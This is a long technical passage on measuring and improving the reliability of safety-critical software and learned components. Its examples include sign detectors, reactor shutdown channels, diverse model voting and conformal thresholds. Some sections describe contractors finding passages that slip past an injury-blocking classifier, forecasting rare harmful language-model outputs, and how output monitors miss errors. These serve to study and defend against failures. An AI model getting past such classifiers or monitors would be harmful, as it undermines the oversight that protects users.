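Here ε is the error that the developers will tolerate and δ is the permitted chance of a larger one. With ε at 1.2 percentage points and δ at 1 in 1,000, the test needs 26,393 independent images. The simplest way to make images independent is to take each from a different sign, but then testers cannot find out whether the network misses the same sign repeatedly. Testing the limit on missed signs requires 14,978 whole approaches, or about 180,000 images, without a missed sign.

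### Passing on average, failing in the snow

A detector can meet a limit on average and still exceed it many times over for one group of signs. The southern airline's detector, for example, stays within Pai's limit overall but misses signs in snow at 25 times the permitted rate.

A zero-failure pass also bounds the failure rate for each group of signs, but the bound is weak for small groups. If a group makes up a share w of all signs, about w × 14,978 of the test signs belong to it, so its bound is roughly 2/w in 10,000. That is 20 in 10,000 for a group with 10% of the signs, and 200 in 10,000 for a group with 1%.

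The alternative is to set a target for every group and test each group separately. The next table gives the number of signs a detector must find without a miss, at 95% confidence per group. The 200 groups could be combinations of 5 kinds of weather, 4 kinds of light and 10 airports.

| Target | Signs needed |
|---|---|
| 2 in 10,000 on average | 14,978 |
| 2 in 10,000 in each of 5 groups | 74,890 |
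| 2 in 10,000 in each of 200 groups | 2,995,600 |
| 20 in 10,000 in each of 5 groups | 7,485 |
| 20 in 10,000 in each of 200 groups | 299,400 |

These totals assume that testers can seek out signs from each group. If they rely on signs encountered in ordinary service, the rarest group determines how long the test takes. To see enough signs from a group that makes up 1% of the total, they would need about 1.5 million signs overall. Ten aircraft that together encounter 60 signs a day would take 68 years to reach that number.

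Testing every group also rejects more good detectors. A detector that misses 0.5 signs in 10,000 in every group passes one zero-failure test 47% of the time, but passes all five only 2.4% of the time. Adding groups does not weaken the protection against bad detectors, though. A detector that exceeds the limit in even one group has at most a 5% chance of passing overall, because it must pass that group's test.

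A workable compromise is a strict limit on the average and a looser limit of 20 in 10,000 for each group. The test of the average already includes enough signs to check the looser limit for any group that makes up at least a tenth of them. The group that makes up 1% has about 150 signs in that test and needs about 1,350 more. Whether 20 in 10,000 is acceptable in snow has to be decided in the safety assessment. One reason to be strict is that pilots also find signs harder to see in snow, so they depend more on the warning. This compromise doesn't help with groups that nobody has recorded, such as the X-rays with chest drains.

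### Backups that fail together

Snow and fog affect both the pilot and the detector, so they are a possible source of common-cause failure. Suppose a pilot overlooks 1 sign in 1,000 and the detector misses 2 in 10,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same sign 2 times in 10 million. But suppose all these errors happen in dense fog, which occurs on 1% of approaches. In fog, the pilot then overlooks 1 sign in 10 and the detector misses 2 in 100. Even if they err independently within the fog, both miss 2 foggy signs in 1,000, or 2 signs in 100,000 overall, which is 100 times the rate if their errors were independent across all approaches.

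The general formula for two fallible parts, A and B, is

P(both fail) = P(A fails) · P(B fails) + Cov(θA, θB)

Here θA and θB are the chances that A and B fail on a particular demand, and the covariance measures how much the demands that are difficult for A are also difficult for B. In the fog example, the covariance is 1.98 in 100,000 and makes up almost all of the result.

*N-version programming* applies the idea of a backup to software. Several teams write the same program separately, and a vote decides between the outputs. Its supporters expected different programmers to make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in the 1980s for *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, using 27 programs written by students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. The students worked from one specification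 and were told not to discuss the project. Their programs had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

Each of the 27 programs first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran each one on a million more and compared its output with that of a trusted 28th program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the tests. At least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two tests, eight programs failed.

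In a million tests, one program from Virginia failed 323 times. A program from Irvine failed only 936 times, but those failures included all 323 tests that the Virginia program failed, so it would have been useless as a backup for that program.

About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make it go wrong in borderline cases. The faults probably overlapped because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. Shared teaching does not explain the overlap, because the common faults they had analysed all involved programs from both universities.

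The same data show that voting still helped a great deal. The average program failed 702 times in a million tests. In an average group of three, at least two programs failed together about 37 times in a million, so a majority vote would have cut failures by a factor of about 19. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 1 joint failure in a million. An engineer who multiplied the separate failure rates would have been right to add the other programs, but would have underestimated the rate of joint failures by a factor of more than 30.

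Knight and Leveson caution that their result may not extend to other applications. Their programs were also short, between 327 and 1,004 lines. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood cite similar findings from other experiments, along with good service records for diverse software in aircraft and railway signalling. They think the main difficulty is showing how much reliability a particular pair of programs has gained.

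Measuring how often two detectors miss the same signs takes about as much testing as treating the pair as one system. Suppose detector A misses 1 sign in 1,000, and an engineer wants to show that a backup misses at most a tenth of those, so that both miss at most 1 in 10,000. By the zero-failure formula, the backup must detect 29 signs in a row that A has missed, and A must be tested on about 29,000 signs to miss that many. Testing the pair as one system against the limit of 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 signs.

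At stricter limits, the calculated reliability depends almost entirely on the assumption that failures are independent. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) consider three programs that run once a second and each fail on one run in a million. If they fail independently, a majority vote fails with a probability of about 1 in 100 million per hour. Without that assumption, the probability could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100. Testing might not reveal that programs fail together. If two programs did so once in 10 million hours, testers would most likely see no joint failure in 100 years.

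### Errors that language models share

N-version programming dates from 1978, but writing a program several times was too expensive for most uses. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started to experiment with it again because language models produce programs cheaply. Shared mistakes, an old concern with the method, are now a bigger one because the versions may all come from one model, or from models trained on much the same text.

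Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Newer models have since been released, so the overlap may have changed.

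Agreement on a wrong answer is particularly harmful when an operator uses a second model as a check. The operator can investigate when the models disagree, but when both give the same wrong answer, the check makes the error look more trustworthy. The 60% applies only to questions that both models got wrong, so it does not show how often they give the same wrong answer across all questions.

A majority vote among models can also fail if they make errors on the same inputs. Three of the models that Vendrow and colleagues tested were each wrong more than 85% of the time when asked which of two events came second. Whatever the overlap in their errors, at least two of the three must have been wrong on more than three quarters of the questions, so a majority vote would have been wrong on those questions too. On other tasks, where the models had different weak spots, a second model would have helped.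 An operator therefore has to measure the overlap on the task in question, because coming from different companies is weak evidence that two models fail independently.

### The hard-wired backup at Sizewell B

Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the east coast of England, has two systems that can each shut down its reactor on their own. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, and its target is a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of at most 1 in 1,000. The secondary system uses fixed circuits instead of software.

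The reactor's backup covers only some faults by design. In a written answer in Hansard (1989), the official report of the British Parliament, a minister explained that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary against "the less unlikely faults". The computer-based primary system is therefore the only protection against the rarest faults.

British inspectors still look for this kind of difference between systems. The nuclear regulator ONR advises in *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) that when the most important safety functions need diverse systems and one uses a computer, at least one other should not. ONR considers 1 in 10,000 the best PFD that anyone can currently justify for a single computer-based system. It is also wary of combining credit from several low-grade systems. Three systems that each fail on 3 demands in 10 would together fail on about 1 in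 37 if they were independent, but ONR accepts a combined claim of no better than about 1 in 10.

The difficulty of assessing Sizewell B led to a new way of calculating the reliability of such a pair. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, replace the backup's failure probability with the probability that it is imperfect. They call a channel *perfect* if its design never causes a critical failure, however long it runs. Let pA be the probability that the complex channel A fails on the next demand, and let pB be the probability that the simple channel B is not perfect.

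The pair cannot fail if A works, and it cannot fail if B is perfect. That leaves only the case in which A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about this case, namely that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The result is

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = pA · pB

The multiplication is valid here because whether B contains a fault was settled before the demand arrived. Learning that B is imperfect doesn't indicate whether A will fail on the next demand, but learning that B has just failed suggests that the demand is a hard one, which makes a failure of A more likely.

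Nobody knows pA and pB exactly, and dependence can return through an assessor's estimates of them. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood what the reactor needs, the assessor should worry about B as well. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C for causes common to both channels and assume that the pair always fails if such a cause exists:

P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) · pA · pB

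If pA is 1 in 1,000, pB is 1 in 100 and C is 1 in 100,000, the bound is about 2 in 100,000. If both channels improved to 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but C would keep the bound at about 1 in 100,000.

A 2005 incident shows how two channels can come to share a cause of failure. An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one that the aircraft's logic had rated healthier could not send its commands. An independent device monitored the fuel level, but its warning was useless because another computer was mistakenly set to ignore it unless both fuel computers had failed.

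Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, examine what assessors can claim when they are unsure of the two probabilities. Littlewood and Rushby summarise one result of that work as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% sure that pA is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% sure that pB is too can be 85% sure that the pair's PFD is below 1 in 100 million. The claim about the pair can be wrong only if at least one of the two judgements is wrong, and the chance of that is at most 5% plus 10%, even if the judgements are related.

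The method's weak point is pB, which Littlewood and Rushby admit nobody has experience assessing. They consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for channels with strong evidence behind them, including a precise specification, a proof that the program satisfies it, and tests without a failure. A single discovered fault invalidates the claim, and the developers must then replace the channel. A backup that can act by itself also adds false alarms, such as needless reactor shutdowns, so it must reliably act when needed and not act otherwise.

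### Why a learned backup rarely qualifies

Under this method, adding a second neural network like Pai's does not lower the bound. Its developers already know that it makes mistakes, so pB is effectively 1 and the bound on the pair is pA × 1, the same as for the first detector alone. The second network may still catch many of the first one's misses, as the student programs did, but the engineer has to show this by testing the two together.

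Better training would not solve the problem, because nobody can specify the task precisely enough to support a claim of perfection. A learned program could be an exception if it had few enough possible inputs for testers to check them all.

A learned component can still serve as channel A, because the method requires only a measured failure probability for that channel. The sign detector might be paired with a short program that compares the aircraft's position with a map of prohibited areas. Suppose the detector misses 20 signs in 10,000, ten times Pai's limit, and the assessors put the probability that the map channel is imperfect at 5%. The bound on the pair's failure probability is then 1 in 10,000, or 1.1 in 10,000 with C at 1 in 100,000, so the pair meets the limit.

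The 5% has to cover faults in the map and the position signal as well as the program, including an outdated map or unreliable GPS at an airport. The bound is also an average of two situations. Leaving common causes aside, there is a 95% chance that the map channel is perfect and the pair never misses a sign, and a 5% chance that the pair misses as many as 20 in 10,000. If every aircraft uses the same map channel, the whole fleet is in the same situation.

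## Finding failing inputs and keeping them out of service

A developer whose detector misses too many signs can add a second channel, such as the map check, or work on the failures directly. The second approach means finding the inputs the detector fails on, then either retraining the network or making sure nobody relies on it for those inputs.

### Why a hunt does not measure reliability

In 1984, Edward Adams published the data on IBM faults that each caused a failure only once in about 5,000 years of use. He used design errors that customers had reported between 1975 and 1980, as Ladkin (2005) recounts in *Taking Software Seriously*. A thousand customers who each run a program for five years accumulate 5,000 years of use, so there is a good chance that one of them will encounter such a fault. Fixing it barely helps any single customer, who would probably never have encountered it.

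The number of faults found in a hunt is therefore a poor guide to reliability, and a higher count can even accompany better reliability. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, report on two releases of a large commercial system with many hundreds of modules. Almost all the faults that testers found before release were in modules that then had almost no faults in service. Testers had probably examined those modules thoroughly and neglected others, but nobody had recorded how much effort went into each.

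Testing that imitates real use finds frequent faults first, so it has diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military-style command and control system whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

Counts of failing inputs mean even less for a learned component, because one failure region can contain any number of them. A team that collects 5,000 images of missed signs, where every sign is half covered in snow, has found only one weakness.

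### Turning a hunt into an estimate

Testers can still use a hunt to estimate the probability of failure if they know how much more often they chose each kind of case than it occurs in use. The technique is called *importance sampling*. Zhao mentions it as a way for one set of tests to serve both purposes. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in use and Q(x) the probability that the tester picks it. Each failure then counts with the weight P(x)/Q(x):

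estimate = (1/n) Σ F(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of tests and F is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The average result over many repetitions of the test is

Σ Q(x) · F(x) · P(x)/Q(x) = Σ P(x) · F(x)

which is the PFD. The Q(x) cancels, so the estimate is unbiased however strongly the tester favours hard cases.

Suppose snow affects 1% of the signs that an airline's aircraft pass. Testers suspect that the detector does poorly in snow, so they draw half of their 10,000 test signs from snowy conditions. The detector misses 100 of the snowy signs and one of the others.

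| Group | Share in use | Tests | Misses | Weight of each miss | Misses added per 10,000 signs in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 1% | 5,000 | 100 | 0.02 | 2.00 |
| Everything else | 99% | 5,000 | 1 | 1.98 | 1.98 |

The system missed 101 of the 10,000 test signs, but its estimated miss rate in real use is about 4 in 10,000. The one miss on an ordinary sign adds as much to that estimate as the hundred misses in snow. Most of the uncertainty also comes from the ordinary signs, because one miss in 5,000 is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 9.5 in 10,000 for that group. Testers who put too much effort into the suspicious group learn too little about the other 99% of signs.

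The method can underestimate the failure rate when Q(x) is zero for inputs that occur in use. Suppose 3 in 10,000 signs are seen in fog at dusk, the detector misses all of them, and the testers never pick one. Their estimate stays at about 4 in 10,000 when the true rate is about 7 in 10,000, and they can't detect the error from their data.

Picking such signs very rarely is hardly better. If the testers choose fog at dusk once in 100,000 tests, each miss there has a weight of 30. About nine test campaigns in ten will contain no such sign, and their estimates will be 3 in 10,000 too low. Most of the rest will contain one, and their estimates will be 27 in 10,000 too high. The estimate is unbiased because these errors cancel on average over many campaigns, but nobody will run that many.

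Testers also need to know Q(x), which they usually don't when they search freely for failures. An engineer who picks out snowy images that look difficult doesn't know how likely each one was to be chosen. To keep an estimate possible, the team has to draw cases at random within each group and record each group's share of the test cases before looking at the results.

### Dividing the inputs into small cells

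*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies the weighted sum at a much finer scale. The method needs a trained classifier, labelled data collected in real use, and a distance r chosen so that any two inputs closer together than r have the same correct answer.

Their main example comes from a challenge set by Siemens Mobility. The inputs are points in a square with sides of length 1, and each belongs to one of two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. The assessment takes four steps.

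1. Estimate r from the smallest distance between two points of different classes, here 0.004013, and divide the square into cells slightly smaller than that. A cell width of 0.004 gives 250 × 250, or 62,500 cells.
2. Estimate how often an input falls in each cell by placing a smooth bump over every data point and adding the bumps up.
3. Feed the classifier random points from each cell and record the share that it gets wrong.
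4. Multiply each cell's share of errors by its probability of use and add up the results.

The output is an estimate of the probability that a random input is misclassified, with an upper confidence bound. The table compares this estimate with ordinary test errors and with an average that weights all cells equally, for the main example and two other sets of artificial points.

| Data | Errors on test data | All cells weighted equally | Cells weighted by use |
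|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse training data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense training data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the main example, weighting by use raises the estimate because the classifier makes most of its errors near the border between the two classes, where points are also common.

Dong and colleagues do not fully explain the gap between the first and last columns. They assume that their data represent real use, in which case the error on held-out data estimates the same probability as the cell method. Yet the cell method gives a figure between 1.5 and almost 10 times lower. One probable cause is how the method treats cells that contain no labelled data. It takes the classifier's majority answer in each of these cells as correct. If the classifier gets a whole cell wrong, the method counts that cell as perfect, so it misses the kind of failure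 region that an assessor most wants to find.

The published upper bound for the main example, 0.4899%, is also doubtful. It is barely above the estimate of 0.4891%, and the method's formula gives the published bound only if the figures listed as variances are really standard deviations. If they are variances, the bound should be about 0.88%.

Images have too many cells to examine them all. The handwritten digits in MNIST have 784 pixels each, and splitting each pixel's range in half would produce about 10²³⁶ cells. Dong and colleagues therefore use a second network to compress each digit into 8 numbers, estimate the frequencies in that smaller space, and examine a random selection of cells around known images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, examining one cell takes 6.74 seconds, so 10,000 cells take about 19 hours. The selection contains only cells around images that somebody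 has already collected, so it would miss a sign in fog at dusk if nobody had photographed one.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts

A language model may give a forbidden answer too rarely for any test of practical size to reveal, yet still give it once millions of people use the model. Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a way to forecast this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They start with a random sample of prompts and measure the probability p that the model produces the unwanted behaviour on each. If the behaviour is producing one particular text, they can calculate p from the model's own probabilities for each successive word, even when p is far too small to observe. For broader behaviours, they have to estimate p by running the model repeatedly on the same prompt.

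They then convert each p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly at high scores. The researchers fit a line to the highest scores in the sample and extend it to the number of prompts expected in service.

In a hypothetical sample of 10,000 prompts, the 100th worst triggers the behaviour once in a million runs (p = 10⁻⁶) and the 10th worst once in 10,000 (p = 10⁻⁴). The exponent goes from −6 to −4, which multiplies it by two thirds. On a straight-line extrapolation, each further step to prompts ten times rarer multiplies it by two thirds again.

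| Prompts this bad or worse | Exponent of p | Chance of the behaviour per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −2.67 | 1 in 464 |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −1.19 | 1 in 15 |

The worst prompt in a million would therefore produce the behaviour about once in 15 runs, even if no prompt in the sample came close to that rate. Jones, Tong and colleagues tested such forecasts on behaviours including help with dangerous chemical synthesis. They report that the forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had sampled.

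Extending the line magnifies small measurement errors. If the 10th worst prompt had triggered the behaviour once in 20,000 runs instead of once in 10,000, the forecast for the last row would be 1 in 38. The forecast also holds only for the population that was sampled. If users write in a language that no test prompt used, their worst prompts could trigger the behaviour much more often than forecast. The method suits a fixed image classifier, whose p is 0 or 1 for every input, only if testers replace p with a more gradual measure, such as how close the network came to the wrong answer.

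### Training against an adversary

In *adversarial training*, people or programs search for inputs that the network gets wrong, the developers add those inputs to the training set with the correct answers, and the cycle repeats. In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used this method to try to bring failures close to zero, as Daniel Ziegler and colleagues describe in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*.

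A language model continued short pieces of fiction, and a second model, the classifier, was meant to block any continuation in which somebody got hurt. Contractors wrote passages that described an injury but slipped past the classifier. Some had a tool that showed which words mattered most to the classifier and suggested replacements. The team then retrained the classifier on the passages that had slipped past it.

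Even before adversarial training, a strict blocking threshold had reduced injurious continuations from about 2.4% to 0.003% on ordinary prompts, close to the limit of what the team could measure. The training raised the average time a contractor needed to find a failure from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

Redwood's later assessment, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), was much less favourable. The team had aimed for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never failed, but they still saw failures on randomly drawn prompts. Adversarial training had not lowered the failure rate on these prompts, and some flagrant failures remained. The team did not call this evidence against the method, because poor choices in the training process could explain the result.

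A doubled search time is therefore weak evidence about reliability in service, because it measures how hard the remaining failures are for a particular group of people to find, not how often users run into them. The random failure rate was 0.003%, so a test of 100,000 continuations would yield about three failures, and even halving the rate would be hard to distinguish from luck.

Part of the problem may be which failures the search looks for. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, explains that the usual adversarial training for image classifiers looks for the small change to each training image that produces the largest loss. That change may belong to a tiny region that random variation almost never reaches. To lower the probability of failure, Zhao proposes training on the widest region of errors instead. If one kind of error covers a millionth of the small changes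 to an image and a milder kind covers a hundredth, an attacker can use either, but the errors ordinary users meet will nearly always be of the second kind. The proposal still lacks an efficient algorithm.

Adversarial training can also worsen performance on ordinary inputs. Dong and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 it reduced estimated failures under small random changes but raised the error rate on unaltered test images from 8.5% to 16.3%. A sign detector with the same trade-off would resist tampering better but miss more unaltered signs.

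### Proving that no input fails

*Formal verification* tries to prove mathematically that a network's outputs have a required property for every input in a region, rather than testing a sample of inputs. It needs the network's parameters, a precise description of the region and the property to be proved. It may find a proof, find a counterexample or run out of time.

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers replaced a very large table of manoeuvres with 45 small neural networks. Each network takes five numbers describing the distance, direction and speed of the two aircraft, and scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) verified properties of these networks. One property is that a network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead of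 the unmanned one and flying towards it.

Each network has 300 internal units, and each unit passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Fixing which units are on and which are off reduces the network to a set of linear equations, which a solver can check exactly. But 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues' program avoids checking most of them by showing early that large groups of patterns cannot occur or cannot violate the property being checked. It proved several properties and found inputs that violated others, which gave the developers exact cases to correct.

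Verification programs have since become much faster. In an international competition in 2022, they proved some properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, but only for small changes to particular images. The rule for ACAS Xu concerns distances and angles, so one proof can cover every encounter of a certain kind. Nobody can describe all images of a No Entry sign in this way, so engineers prove only that the answer stays the same within a small distance of a given photograph. A detector could have such a proof for each of 10,000 photographs and still miss the next sign, because the new image will not be within that distance of any of them. The proof also has no value if the answer for the original photograph was wrong.

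*Randomised smoothing* scales to larger networks because it uses only the network's outputs. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, takes the most common answer, and calculates how far someone could alter the image without changing that answer. The calculation relies on a sample of noisy copies, so the result holds with a chosen level of confidence, not certainty. The result again applies to one image at a time.

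Even an exact proof may not hold for a network running on a computer, because computers round numbers. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2021 that rounding can let an attacker fool networks that had passed verification based on exact arithmetic. Dong and colleagues suggest using proofs more modestly, as evidence about single cells. If a proof covers 60% of a cell, the assessor can cautiously count the other 40% as failures.

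### Restricting where the system works

An operator who knows a failure region but cannot remove it may be able to avoid it. The simplest way is to write an *operating domain*, a list of conditions in which people may rely on the system. The northern airline's detector missed 5.9 signs in 10,000, of which 5 were in snow. Without snow, it misses 1 in 10,000, half of Pai's limit. But the airline loses the warning for the 10% of signs its aircraft pass in snow.

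Restricting a system to an operating domain keeps failing inputs out only if somebody can recognise the excluded conditions before relying on the output. For example, a check of the morning's weather report can miss snow that fell overnight and still covers a sign. Nobody would think to exclude airports that lack a strip of yellow paint unless a search for failures had already shown that the network depends on the paint.

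An *input monitor* makes this judgement automatically, for each image. It may measure how far an image differs from the training data, or how unsure the network seems, and it flags images above some threshold. Let e be the probability that the network fails on a demand, and let m be the probability that the monitor raises no flag *given that the network fails*. By the definition of conditional probability, the share of demands on which an error gets through is

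P(network fails and no flag) = e · m

Developers often measure a monitor's miss rate on some other collection, such as images of dense fog. Suppose a detector misses 20 signs in 10,000 and its monitor fails to flag 1% of foggy images. Multiplying these rates gives 0.2 unflagged misses in 10,000, a tenth of the limit. But if half of the detector's misses happen in fog and half in clear air at airports without the yellow paint, the monitor may flag none of the clear-air misses. In that case m is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 100%, or 50.5%, and about 10 misses in 10,000 get through.

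To meet the limit, the monitor has to catch at least 90% of the detector's actual errors. As with a second detector, showing this takes about as many signs as testing the detector and monitor as a single system. Searching for errors can find them much faster, but it finds the ones that are easy to search for, so the testers have to reweight them as in importance sampling.

### Handing over to somebody else

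A flag helps only if something better happens next. In *abstention*, the system gives no answer and hands the case to a person or a simpler fallback. The fallback can fail too, so the full calculation has a second term. If the monitor flags a share r of all demands and the fallback fails on a share h of those, then

P(failure) = e · m + r · h

Suppose a pilot judges the 3% of signs that a self-taxiing aircraft's monitor flags. If the pilot gets 1 in 100 of these wrong, the second term alone is 3 in 10,000, which is above the limit even with a perfect monitor. h should be measured on flagged cases, which are harder than average, and with people interrupted during another task. The remote assistant who misjudged a stopped school bus in Austin was this kind of fallback.

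For a backup like Pai's warning, abstaining can be worse than answering badly. In the earlier example of dense fog, the pilot overlooks 1 sign in 10 and the detector misses 2 in 100, so both miss 2 signs in 1,000. If the detector switches itself off in fog, the pilot still misses 1 sign in 10, and nothing catches those misses, so fifty times as many signs are missed. The detector's record improves because nobody counts failures while it is off. Switching it off makes sense only if the crew then does something different, such as stopping or asking the control tower for guidance.

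Pan and colleagues count a justified handover as a success, which gives developers a reason to build systems that detect cases they cannot handle. But a chatbot that referred every customer to a person would then never fail. A target that counts abstention as success must therefore also limit how often the system may abstain.

A fallback can be a rule rather than a person. Dong and colleagues' hazard analysis for a simulated underwater inspection vehicle requires the vehicle to keep the maximum safe distance whenever it is uncertain what an object is. This is a good fallback because it is simple and does not depend on the classifier. An aircraft that has to leave a runway quickly may not have an equally good fallback.

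### Conformal guarantees hold on average

*Conformal prediction* can set a threshold with a mathematical guarantee that holds for any network and any distribution of inputs. Suppose the detector scores each approach by how likely it is that a No Entry sign is present. The developers collect 4,999 approaches with real signs that the network did not see in training, and use the lowest score among them as the threshold. In service, the system warns whenever a score is at or above it.

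The next sign is missed only if its score is lower than all 4,999. If it comes from the same source as the others, each of the 5,000 signs is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the chance that the new one does is at most 1 in 5,000, which is Pai's limit of 2 in 10,000. This holds however good or bad the network is, but a poor network causes more false alarms. If a single buried sign in the collection scored almost zero, the threshold would be almost zero, and the warning would sound nearly all the time.

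The guarantee is an average over the possible collections of 4,999 signs. Some collections happen to contain no difficult signs, which makes the threshold too high. The chance that the system built from any one collection misses more than 2 signs in 10,000 is 0.9998⁴⁹⁹⁹, or about 37%. The zero-failure test limits that chance to 5%, so it needs 14,978 signs rather than 4,999.

Second, the guarantee is an average over all kinds of signs. If 1% of signs are in snow and every miss is on one of those signs, the detector can miss 2% of them, a hundred times the limit, while still meeting the guarantee. The developers can repeat the procedure for snow alone, but they have to choose that group in advance and collect 4,999 snowy signs, which would take about 500,000 approaches in ordinary service. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues proved in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*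 (2021) that, without further assumptions, no useful method can extend such a guarantee to every individual input.

The ranking argument also fails if conditions change. A threshold set on summer approaches has no guarantee in January, because the January signs come from a different source.

### When the network changes

Retraining is the obvious way to repair a failure region, but teaching a network to recognise signs in snow can also change what it does at night, because all its outputs depend on a shared set of parameters. Suppose retraining cuts the misses in snow from 50 to 10 per 10,000 but raises those at night from 1 to 3. The northern airline's overall rate falls from 5.9 to 2.5 per 10,000. The southern airline's aircraft rarely encounter snow, so its rate rises from 0.8 to 1.2.

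Littlewood and Strigini raised this problem for ordinary software. A fix can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault can be than the old one. Most mathematical models of debugging assume that every fix works, or that occasional bad fixes average out. Littlewood and Strigini see only one way to gain confidence that a fix hasn't introduced a new fault, which is to run the changed program for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

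Pan and colleagues treat retraining like a repair, and ask developers to document every change and retest the affected parts. Engineers can often show that changing one module of ordinary software leaves another untouched, but retraining may slightly change every parameter, so the affected part is usually the whole network. Pan and colleagues apply the same rule to systems that alter themselves, so each update such a system keeps becomes a new version that people have to qualify and monitor again.

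Much of the supporting work survives an update. The hazard analysis, the operational profile and the rules for judging an output describe the task and its surroundings, so they remain valid until the task or its surroundings change. Recorded approaches can also be reused, since a computer can replay them through the new network in hours, unless they influenced the update. If the detector fails its acceptance test and the developers train it on the signs it missed, retesting it on those signs mostly shows that the network has learned them. The developers need new signs for the retest, just as a tester of language models needs new problems once the old ones have leaked.

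The old test *results* carry over only if the two versions behave almost identically. The new network can fail where the old one succeeded only if their outputs differ, so

P(new fails) ≤ P(old fails) + P(outputs differ)

Suppose earlier tests showed with 95% confidence that the old detector's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If the old and new versions agree on about 60,000 recorded approaches, the chance that they differ is below 0.5 in 10,000, also with 95% confidence. The new detector's failure rate is then below 1.5 in 10,000 with at least 90% confidence, because each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong and these chances add up to at most 10%. The recordings don't need labels, because the comparison uses only the detectors' outputs. This works well for moving a network to a different computer chip, but retraining that repairs a weakness changes too many outputs for the bound to be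 useful.

Since 2022, Congress has allowed the FDA to approve a medical device together with a *predetermined change control plan* for later updates. In guidance issued in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the planned changes, their risks, and the data and tests that each new version must pass. A company that makes a system for reading retinal photographs could plan to retrain it for a new camera, with a minimum sensitivity fixed in advance. If the new version passes, the company can release it without a new application, though changes outside the plan may need one.

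For road vehicles, UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to have an approved process for managing software updates. They must check whether an update affects anything the vehicle's approval covers and, if it does, go back to the approval authority before releasing it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles without prior approval, and the regulator acts afterwards through investigations and recalls. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act will require a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system. For systems that keep learning in service, it exempts changes the provider planned and documented in the original assessment.

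Plans approved in advance suit learned systems, which developers may want to update several times a year, but they can let a bad version pass by luck. A detector that exceeds the failure limit has up to a 5% chance of passing a zero-failure test. If a developer trains 20 versions that are all slightly over the limit and gives each a fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A plan that fixes only the test and its threshold would allow the release of that version, so plans also have to limit the number of attempts or require the developer to report the failed ones.
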